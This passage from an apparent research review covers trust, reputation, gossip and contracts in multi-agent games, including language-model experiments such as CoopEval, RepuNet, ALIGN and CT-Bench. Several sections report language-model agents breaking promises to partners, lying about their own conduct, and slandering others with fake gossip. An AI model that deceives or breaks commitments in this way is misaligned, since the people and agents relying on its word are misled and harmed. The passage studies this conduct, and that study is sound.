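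The detector also counts harm as defection. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat harms the cheat, so the cheat's detector would mark the refusal as a defection. Image scoring had the same flaw, but here each agent applies its own standard, and the cheat can fine the agent that refused to help.

Tang and colleagues did not test what happens when agents misread moves. Suppose each agent in their public goods game, with fines of 0.7 coins, mistakes 5% of the others' contributions for defections. Each contributor would then lose an average of 0.14 coins per round to undeserved fines and another 0.14 by imposing them. The combined loss of 0.28 coins is 14% of the 2 coins each contributor gains from full cooperation, so cooperation would still be worthwhile.

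The adaptive part of the method may be more vulnerable. If an honest partner appears to defect 5% of the time because of misreadings, fines can't lower that rate. Unless the method's tolerance is above 5%, the formula will count nearly every period as a failure and reduce the chance of a fine towards zero. The partner could then start actually defecting with little risk.

### A trust score that falls faster than it rises

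A trust score lets an agent react to a partner's whole history, including how badly the partner has behaved and how long ago. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) models this with two numbers between 0 and 1 for each partner, current trust (*T*) and reputation damage (*R*), which records past violations. "Coopetition" is a business term for cooperating and competing with the same partner. *T* is a confidence score, not an estimated probability that the partner will cooperate.

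The agent first compares its partner's contribution with what it expected, which gives a signal *s* between −1 and 1. With the standard settings, trust changes after each round by

0.10 × *s* × (1 − *T*) × (1 − *R*) if the partner did better than expected

0.30 × *s* × *T* × (1 + 0.5*D*) if it did worse

*D* is how much the agent depends on its partner, from 0 to 1, so a violation by a more important partner does more harm. Each violation also adds 0.60 × |*s*| × (1 − *R*) to the reputation damage, which otherwise fades by 3% per round.

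Suppose Northnet's agent starts with a trust score of 0.80 and no record of violations by Southnet's agent. Southnet's agent withholds its logs once and then cooperates in every round. The table uses the strongest possible signals and sets *D* to zero.

| Time | Trust | Reputation damage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defection | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right after it | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 5 cooperative rounds later | 0.65 | 0.52 |
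| 10 rounds later | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 16 rounds later | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 35 rounds later | 0.95 | 0.21 |

One defection thus takes 16 rounds of full cooperation to repair. Without the reputation term, it would take 8.

The term 1 − *R*, which Pant and Yu call a "trust ceiling", slows the recovery of trust but does not cap it. Right after the defection the term is 0.40, but trust is already at 0.56 and keeps rising. In their own simulations, trust was typically 11% higher 35 rounds after a severe violation than before it, although they argue that damaged relationships cannot return to their original state.

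The agents lose trust faster than they gain it because Pant and Yu built in that assumption from research on people, not because any agent learned to give violations more weight. As validation, they report that the ratio between the two rates had a median of 3 across 78,125 combinations of settings. But they chose both rates themselves, from ranges centred on 0.30 and 0.10, so the median of 3 follows from their choice.

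How fast trust falls relative to how fast it rises depends on its current level. With a clean record and *D* at zero, a defection removes three times as much trust as a cooperative round adds only when trust is 0.5. It removes 12 times as much at 0.8 and the same amount at 0.25.

Asymmetric scores also make an agent too suspicious when it sometimes misreads moves. Suppose that Southnet's agent always cooperates, but Northnet's agent mistakes 5% of those moves for full defections. Under these rules, Northnet's trust score for Southnet averages only about 0.70 in the long run, although Northnet's agent reads 95% of the moves as cooperative. If it treated the score as the probability of cooperation in the assurance game with a 75% confidence threshold, it would often defect against a partner that had never defected.

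### Which learners did well in the trust games

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) built 20 simulated business relationships and trained 16 learning algorithms on them. Five of the relationships have changing trust scores. In one trust game, two agents divide an endowment between a joint project and themselves for 100 rounds, and the game ends early if trust collapses. Another starts after a crisis, and both agents aim to rebuild trust to 90% within 150 rounds. The printed rule for updating trust has the same rates as before but omits the reputation term, so if the software follows it, trust recovers faster than in the table above.

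| Method | How it learns | Average score in the trust games |
|---|---|---|
| Independent soft actor-critic | Each agent alone | 65,496 |
| COMA | Shared information during training | 58,567 |
| Tit-for-tat | No learning | 44,762 |
| Random play | No learning | 32,418 |
| MAPPO | Shared information during training | 28,990 |
| Independent A2C | Each agent alone | 18,210 |
| Self-play PPO | Against copies of itself | 17,510 |

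Only six of the learning algorithms beat tit-for-tat, and the three lowest-scoring ones did worse than random play. Pant and Yu suggest that learning alone works better when agents' own actions change the trust between them. Their best independent learner, soft actor-critic, beat the best method with shared information by about 8% in their main comparison. But independent A2C, which also learns alone, earned little more than a quarter as much as soft actor-critic, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than whether agents shared information. Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for varied behaviour and reuses old experience. These features may have helped it learn that sustained cooperation earns more, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of either one.

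These scores measure earnings, so they don't show directly which algorithms keep cooperating. Each agent's reward included a share of its partners' payoffs, weighted by how much it depended on them. In the game based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, for example, Sony's agent received 86% of Samsung's payoff on top of its own. The learners were therefore less selfish than those in most of the earlier experiments. Pant and Yu give contribution levels for soft actor-critic in a separate set of group games, where it steadily contributed 35% to 45% of what it could.

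A separate audit tested for ways to exploit partners by playing fixed sequences of moves in the games, rather than letting the trained agents choose. Switching abruptly to defection never let the defector gain at its partners' expense. This result reflects how the games punish defection and does not show that a trained agent would refrain from exploiting a partner if it could.

### First-hand and second-hand evidence

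An agent meeting a new partner has no first-hand evidence, so it may have to rely on what others report. Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, compared agents that used different kinds of evidence by having them play against 47 fixed strategies. Each match lasted 25 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

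One agent used only its own experience. Another used only reports from witnesses, giving more weight to credible ones. A third combined the two:

trust = (1 − *β*) × own estimate + *β* × witnesses' estimate

The weight *β* is larger when the agent has little experience of its own. For example, after three cooperative moves and one defection, the agent's own estimate of the probability of cooperation is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. If witnesses estimate it at 40% and *β* is 0.25, the combined estimate is 60%.

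| Evidence used | Average total score | Score against probing strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witnesses | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Witnesses only | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Own experience only | 61.4 | 33.2 |

The overall difference between first-hand and second-hand evidence was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.69). The gap was larger against probing strategies, which defect early or occasionally to see what they can get away with. This fits the idea that warnings help most before an agent has experience of its own, but Babashov and Gini did not test that gap separately. The agent that combined both sources scored exactly the same as the witness-only agent against every type of opponent, so its own experience seems to have added nothing.

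These results are a poor guide to trust in a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs define a different game, Chicken. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 and mutual defection −1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. An agent facing a defector therefore does better by cooperating, and greater trust in a partner makes defection more attractive in a single round. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that a high score can come from exploitation as easily as from cooperation, and they didn't report cooperation rates.

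Babashov and Gini report no results for an agent without a trust model, so their experiment can't show whether keeping trust scores helps. They also designed one agent to lie about others. It earned only 45.2 points, but they did not measure how much its lies hurt the agents that believed them.

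## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers usually have to build and train a reinforcement-learning agent for one mechanism at a time, so they can't easily compare contracts with reputation. With a language model, they can explain the rules of either in plain words. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues gave the same six models the same games and changed only the mechanism.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. These models and those in the other experiments below date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores may not hold for the stronger models now in use.

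### Four games and four mechanisms

CoopEval's games include the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5.

The third is the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller that drops to 4 earns 6. Undercutting also raises a seller's earnings when both are at 4 or at 3, so two sellers who reason carefully both end up naming 2.

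In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest more money with a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the investor invests, both get 10 when the trustee shares, but the trustee gets 20 and the investor gets nothing when the trustee keeps everything. If the investor holds back, it gets 6 when the trustee shares and 4 when the trustee doesn't. The investor therefore defects only out of fear that the trustee won't share, and should invest if it is at least 50% sure that the trustee will. The trustee always earns more by keeping the money.

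The models played each game once without help, and then with each of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round. In the brief version, they see what a partner did in recent games. The fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners in turn.
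- **Mediation.** Each player can hand its move to a mediator, whose rule everyone knows.
- **Contracts.** Players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each action, and it takes effect only if all of them sign.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

### What the theorem promises

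Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation between selfish agents. If some outcome of a game gives every player more than an equilibrium of that game does, mediation and contracts can sustain that outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller reputation records can do the same if the chance of another round is high enough.

The equilibrium is also "subgame perfect", which means following the strategy remains each player's best choice at every point in the game, even after someone defects. Players therefore have a reason to carry out the punishments they threaten.

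The proof adapts Grim to each mechanism. Once somebody departs from the better outcome, players return to the worse one. A mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates to it. A contract lets each player that does its part collect a large payment from every other player. With reputation, a player becomes "bad" if it defects when all its partners are good, much as under simple standing.

Applying that last rule requires the partners' own records back to the first round. With the brief records, the proof establishes only an ordinary equilibrium, in which a threat can deter defection even if nobody would want to carry it out. The same weaker result applies to repetition and reputation as the models played them, because the models saw only three rounds of history.

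Agents can still gain more by cooperating under these settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each of at least three later rounds. Weighted by the chance that each round happens, the first three losses total 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points. The margin is proportionally smaller in the trust game, where a trustee gains 10 points by keeping the money and loses at least 11.7.

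The theorem doesn't predict that agents will cooperate, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Agents that expect others to defect have no reason to cooperate first.

### How much each mechanism achieved

The table gives the share of possible gains that the models obtained, from 0% for universal defection to 100% for full cooperation. The averages are from CoopEval, and the figures for single games are its average payoffs converted to this scale.

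| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, brief records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

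Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts and mediation worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts were also easier to follow, because cooperating earns more once a good contract is in force. A good mediator helps only if players delegate to it, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do.

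Contract payments only move points between players, so a group can score highly under contracts even when the points are divided very unequally. The Gemini model that answers directly averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, though the standard error of its score was 0.62. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. An owner might prefer an agent that is more careful about which contracts it signs.

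### When better-scoring models spread

People may switch to whichever model earns them the most, so Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which this happens. The six models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population gain share from those that earn less.

| Mechanism | Gains with equal shares | Gains after better-scoring models spread |
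|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, models that sometimes cooperate lose points to models that never do, and the cooperative models disappear. With a mechanism, erratic and exploitative models do badly once easily exploited models become rare. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-best score to the second-worst. The result for repetition is the most striking because repetition doesn't need a mediator or a court to enforce a contract.

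The simulation changes only how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn, and no agent designed to exploit them enters, so the near-perfect scores show only what selection among these six would produce. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because a model's score there depends on a changing group of partners.

### Why reputation did worst

The models' written reasoning offers one clue. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players, label the considerations behind each decision. Under reputation, 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, a far higher share than under any other mechanism. The models never mentioned reciprocity under reputation, although some did under repetition.

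In the first round, before any agent had a record, all the models except the two Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. When a partner had defected in its last game, models defected 80% to 100% of the time, which is roughly what a strategy of punishing defection requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

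That last finding may not mean that the models distrusted cooperators. A partner lacks a record only in the first round. By later rounds, a model may have been exploited, and a partner's one cooperative move may have followed two defections. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a good record with a general decline in cooperation. Even so, a good record evidently did little to make other agents cooperate.

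The payoffs also gave an agent told to maximise its points reason to conclude that its reputation wasn't worth protecting. In the public goods game with fuller records, the Gemini model that reasons averaged 0.95 points, less than it would have earned if nobody contributed. Qwen3-30B, which was more willing to free-ride in the first round, averaged 1.15.

Giving agents a fuller record of past games made things worse, although in theory they need this information to tell a justified punishment from a plain defection. The record is a nested list of a partner's last games, then the earlier games of each opponent in them, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that either the information itself or the way they wrote it down confused the models. They also varied the length of the records, but only in the prisoner's dilemma.

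| Rounds of history shown | Gains with brief records | Gains with fuller records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

Two rounds worked better than three or four, but four worked no worse than three, so this is weak evidence for a steady decline with more rounds. With brief records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% cut the gains from 54% to 32%. This is harder to explain, because a longer expected game should make a good reputation more valuable.

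Changing partners also spreads the damage that one erratic agent does. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Under repetition, this harms only the players in its own game, but under reputation, its partners may defect in response. Those defections enter their records, and later partners have to work out who defected first. This fits Heller and Mohlin's theory, in which a few agents with fixed habits can undo cooperation based on reputation.

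Reputation worked much better where fear was the main obstacle to cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which full cooperation earns 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two kinds of reputation record, the highest scores of any mechanism. Among the four dilemmas, reputation did best in the trust game, where one of the two players defects only out of fear. The records seem to have reduced defection out of fear quite well but to have done little to deter defection out of greed.

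### The instruction to maximise points

Every CoopEval prompt tells the model to maximise its own points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma the way to do that is to defect. The 7% baseline therefore mostly shows that the models understood the game and followed the instruction. It is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if its owner asked it to work with Southnet's agent to find a network fault.

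Tewolde and colleagues defend the instruction by arguing that these games are dilemmas only if points capture everything an agent cares about. The instruction also makes their positive results more convincing. The most common reasons for cooperating under the mechanisms were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium reasoning, so that cooperation didn't depend on the models being kind. But they report no version without the instruction, so CoopEval doesn't show how much of the defection it caused.

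The instruction also matters for the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, and Li and Shirado found a similar pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2025). In CoopEval, two models without special reasoning training or settings, Qwen3-30B and the direct-answer Gemini, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer without reasoning at length. If so, comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models no longer isolates the effect of reasoning.

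### RepuNet: reputation with altruists in the group

Other experimenters have had far more success with reputation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents, all powered by GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the partner for future encounters and whether to gossip about it to another agent.

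The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments in which the trustee could break its promise about how to divide the returns. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds. In the third row, agents could still gossip but formed no assessments.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
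|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prompts described half of the agents as altruistic or community-minded and the other half as rational and self-interested. The altruists can't account for the whole result. Even if all ten always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested agents must have cooperated about 86% of the time for the group to reach 93%, assuming all agents made equally many moves. Without RepuNet, the altruists cooperated in at most 18% of their moves, so their descriptions alone produced little cooperation. They may still have given others early cooperators to reward, and Ren and colleagues tested no group without them.

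Removing gossip also made little difference. It lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, perhaps because about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive and so gave little warning about defectors. Without gossip, an agent knows only what it has experienced itself, so there is no reputation in the sense used here, which requires information to reach agents who weren't involved. The experiment is better evidence for the effects of letting agents choose their partners and making them write down what they think of each other than for the effect of reputation.

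The rating task may have influenced the agents directly. After every game, the prompts told them to rate themselves and others on trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate. Having to grade its own helpfulness gives an agent a fairly strong hint about what the experimenters want. Ren and colleagues don't report a version with neutral criteria, so the effect of this hint is unknown.

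### Gossip among self-interested agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used no altruistic agents and told every agent to pursue its own long-term return. Their design, ALIGN, makes gossip public. They test it mainly with the donation game from the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which a donor who helps loses *c* points and the recipient gains *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. After each encounter, the recipient posts a message about the donor for the whole group to read, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

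Suppose that the group helps only agents with a clean record. A donor that helps loses *c* now and gains *b* as a recipient in the next round, and the same exchange repeats for as long as the game lasts. If an agent values a point in the next round at *γ* points now, helping is worthwhile when *γb* is at least *c*, or

*γ* ≥ *c* / *b*

Gossip can sustain cooperation only in a game with no known end. If everyone knows which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation with or without gossip. Without gossip, cooperation also fails in a game with no known end, because nobody learns how a donor treated other players.

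| Model | Type | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, normal mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

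These are averages over five runs in the endless game, with *γ* at 0.99, and some of them come from runs that differed widely. Judging from the group scores, each agent made only four donation decisions, so the experiment can't show whether gossip would sustain cooperation over hundreds of rounds.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative. In games with a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some chat models helped a great deal. Cooperation also fell when later points counted for less, especially among reasoning models. But with gossip in the endless game, the two types cooperated about equally, averaging 85% and 87%. These results suggest that free-riding by reasoning models is more a response to the game than a fixed trait. They also fit CoopEval, where agents told to be selfish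 cooperated once a mechanism made it worthwhile.

Gossip is easy to fake, so Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, these two still earned less than the ordinary agents, who could compare the messages with their own experience and gradually stopped helping agents that kept defecting. When agents could report on themselves, weaker models sometimes lied about their own conduct, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

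### Why reputation worked there and not in CoopEval

Reputation sustained cooperation in RepuNet and ALIGN but mostly failed in CoopEval, and the three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | CoopEval | RepuNet | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' goal | Own points | Half self-interested, half altruistic | Own long-term return |
| Models in a group | Six different ones | One | Apparently one |
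| What agents learn about others | A list of past moves | Own written assessments and private gossip | Public messages that judge the donor |
| Choice of partner | No | Yes | No |

Neither altruists nor a choice of partner can be essential to cooperation, because ALIGN had neither. A more plausible explanation is that ALIGN's game was unusually easy. Its agents discounted the next round by only 1%, while CoopEval's game had a 20% chance of ending after every round. But CoopEval's own tests count against this, since a longer expected game didn't raise cooperation there. ALIGN's donation game is also no easier than CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma by Heller and Mohlin's standard, because in both games a player gains as much by defecting against a cooperator as against a defector.

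The best-supported explanation is that CoopEval's agents had no shared standard for judging conduct. They saw that a partner had played A1 against another agent and had to decide how to interpret it. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately provided no standard, to see whether norms would emerge, and left records with explicit norms for later work. ALIGN's messages include both what a donor did and the witness's disapproval. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Agreeing on what the numbers meant helped, but several models still did worse than with full messages.

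That comparison changes only the messages, so it is stronger evidence than any contrast between the three studies. It also suggests that network operators might do little for trust between agents by listing every refusal to share logs in a registry, but could do much more by adding notes such as "refused without reason during an outage".

Two other differences could still matter. CoopEval mixed strong and weak models, whereas agents running on the same model probably interpret messages similarly and may agree on a norm without discussing it. The prompts could also have encouraged cooperation, because an agent asked to praise or criticise others can easily infer that the group expects it. Adding ALIGN's messages to CoopEval's mixed groups, with everything else unchanged, would separate these explanations.

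### Contracts that agents negotiate in words

CoopEval's contracts only attach payments to a short list of actions. Real agreements have to specify who does what and when, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player board game on a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares. Each move onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player holds almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so they often need each other's chips to cross. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise.

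In the main version, players can't hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to pay for a partner's later move, and they can break the promise when the time comes. A player that has already crossed, or no longer needs help, has an obvious reason to do so. Before play starts, the two can also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and the software makes the payments automatically.
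- A point-sharing contract gives a player up to 20 of its partner's points if the partner finishes.
- A natural-language contract is simply the negotiation itself, which another language model consults at every move to decide what the players agreed.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. A joint score of 1 means both players finished by the shortest route.

| Arrangement | Joint score | Both players finished | Promises broken |
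|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Coded tile contract | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Point-sharing contract | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |
| Natural-language contract | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |

The joint score overstates cooperation. On a quarter of the boards both players can finish alone, and on half only one can, so two players who never dealt with each other could score about 0.5. Promises alone captured roughly 54% of the possible gains above that baseline, and coded tile contracts captured 78%.

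Coded contracts barely changed how often the models broke the promises they still made. The contracts helped because the models made 38% fewer promises and relied on automatic payments instead. So the contracts replaced trust more than they built it, as did the binding deals that reinforcement-learning agents made.

On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68%, while the stronger player did not gain significantly. A selfish stronger player therefore had no reason to sign, but point-sharing should have given it one. For example, if the weaker player needs one chip, the stronger player scores 70 without a deal and the weaker player scores 0. If the stronger player supplies the chip in return for 10 points, they score 75 and 65. Yet with point-sharing contracts, both players beat their no-deal scores on only 10% of these boards. The models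 were willing to sign, but often failed to find terms that benefited both players.

Natural-language contracts did the most harm when both players needed help. Each player needed two chips from the other, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. Players with coded contracts made further deals to cover the rest, and both finished 79% of the time. Players with natural-language contracts made about half as many further deals, and both finished only 46% of the time, compared with 61% when they had no contract. Models that turned down a further deal cited the existing contract as their reason in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

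Misreading by the judge can't explain this, because a check of 1,155 moves it had approved under natural-language contracts found only three errors. The players seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it settled everything. A coded contract lists exactly which squares it covers, so missing squares are probably easier to notice. Northnet's and Southnet's agents could make the same mistake if they agreed to "share all relevant logs" and then stopped asking for the particular files they needed.

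In a separate test with GPT-4.1, openness during the negotiation also favored the stronger player. It gained a net 12.9 points from point-sharing contracts when both players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. When it could see how badly its partner needed help, it could demand more points. An agent that reveals its owner's situation to win trust may therefore get its contract, but on worse terms.

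## How much cooperation scores vary, and why

Suppose an experimenter runs the same game ten times and the agents cooperate in half of all moves. They may have cooperated half the time in every run, or always cooperated in five runs and always defected in the other five. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation (SD) of the ten run averages is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second (0.53 with the usual correction for small samples). Cooperation can also vary within each run, over time or between agents.

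| What happens | Mean | SD between runs | SD over time in a run | SD between agents in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent cooperates in half its moves throughout | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five runs cooperate fully, five defect fully | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every run spends half its time in full cooperation and half in full defection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In every run, half the agents always cooperate and half never do | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

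Northnet's agent should choose its partners carefully if half the agents never cooperate. If the whole group switches between cooperating and defecting, choosing a partner won't help, but waiting might.

A small experiment can easily miss a split between runs. If one run in five collapses, an experiment with five runs has a 33% chance of containing no collapse. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

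### Swings within a single run

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) simulated populations in which successful strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma spread and mutation occasionally introduced new ones. The populations kept cycling from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

The payoffs that Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) give in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* show why. Two players meet for ten rounds, and each round earns them 5, 3, 1 or 0.1 points. Tit-for-tat players also lose a small amount for having to remember their partner's last move. If that amount is 0.8 points, the totals are:

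| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Always defects | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

Among constant defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 8.3 points while the defectors earn 10. But in a small population, tit-for-tat players can reach a share of about 10% by luck. They then meet each other often enough to earn more than the defectors, and they take over. Once nobody defects, unconditional cooperators earn 0.8 points more than tit-for-tat players and gradually replace them. When unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population, a newly arrived defector earns more than anyone else, and defection returns.

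Imhof and colleagues found that a population's mix of strategies, averaged over time, can be entirely tit-for-tat even though the population still passes through universal defection now and then. The average alone would wrongly suggest that the population had settled on reciprocity. Bladon and colleagues add that the standard equations, which assume an infinite population, can predict a steady mix of strategies where a finite population keeps swinging, because random changes repeatedly push it away from that mix and start another swing.

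Cooperation breaks down in the same way in simulations with many more strategies. A new strategy that does as well as the established one spreads by chance, which allows a third strategy to succeed where it could not have before. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that such indirect invasions account for over 80% of the transitions in cycles when populations exceed 500. It also warns that the cycles appear only if simulations run long enough.

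Even two learning agents can seem settled for a long time before their behaviour changes. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, trained two Q-learners on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents could not see earlier moves, so neither could punish the other, and defection was always the better choice. In one run they seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, but it broke down after about two million steps, and their cooperation rates eventually began to oscillate indefinitely.

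Cooperation lasted so long because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it just took, so two agents that mostly cooperate rarely find out what defection would earn. If an agent's estimate for cooperating is 12 points higher than its estimate for defecting, it tries defection about once in 160,000 steps under the rule used here, and each try corrects only 1% of the error. An experimenter who stopped after 100,000 steps would have reported stable cooperation.

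### Runs that start alike

Groups of language-model agents can diverge even when the experimenter changes nothing between runs. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of a model write strategies for a donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

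GPT-4o agents' resources declined in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved at first and then had a "cooperation crash". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed cooperation in three runs and failed to in two. In the first generation, they gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in the failed runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones.

Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group will fail to cooperate if its initial generosity falls below some threshold. That's plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if initial generosity had no effect, the two runs that failed would be the two that started out least generous 10% of the time. Each run cost $10.21 with Claude and nine cents with Gemini, so they could have afforded more.

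Their index also exaggerates differences between runs. It is the average amount that agents hold at the end, and donations compound because recipients later give away part of what they received. If every agent always gives away 50%, the average ends at about 394 units. At 75% it is about 3,480, and at 100% it is 30,720. One run at 50% and one at 100% would therefore average more than four times as much as two runs at 75%, so the highest-scoring run may account for most of a five-run average.

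Cooperation scores can rise over generations even if generous agents did no better, because new agents may write more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their Claude results fit this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different game by adding a comparison condition without selection.

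Some of the variation comes from randomness in the models, which experimenters can't fully switch off. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) repeated identical games in which six players each made ten moves. At temperature zero, ten repeats of the same game still produced 5.5 different sequences of moves on average, compared with 6.6 at a temperature of 0.7.

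### Tipping into complete distrust

Small differences can decide the outcome when suspicion of one partner spreads to others. In *Maintaining trust when agents can engage in self-deception*, Babino, Makse and colleagues (2018) simulated 100,000 agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network. For each neighbour, an agent counts defections (*a*) and cooperative moves (*b*), expects defection with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and cooperates if that probability is low enough.

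Two biases, both taken from research on people, distort the estimate. With "Projection", an agent treats its own defections as evidence that everyone else is likely to defect. With "Paranoia", it shifts its estimate towards the worse possibilities, more so when evidence is scarce. In one setting, an agent that has counted 1 defection in 12 moves is as suspicious as an unbiased agent that has counted 4.

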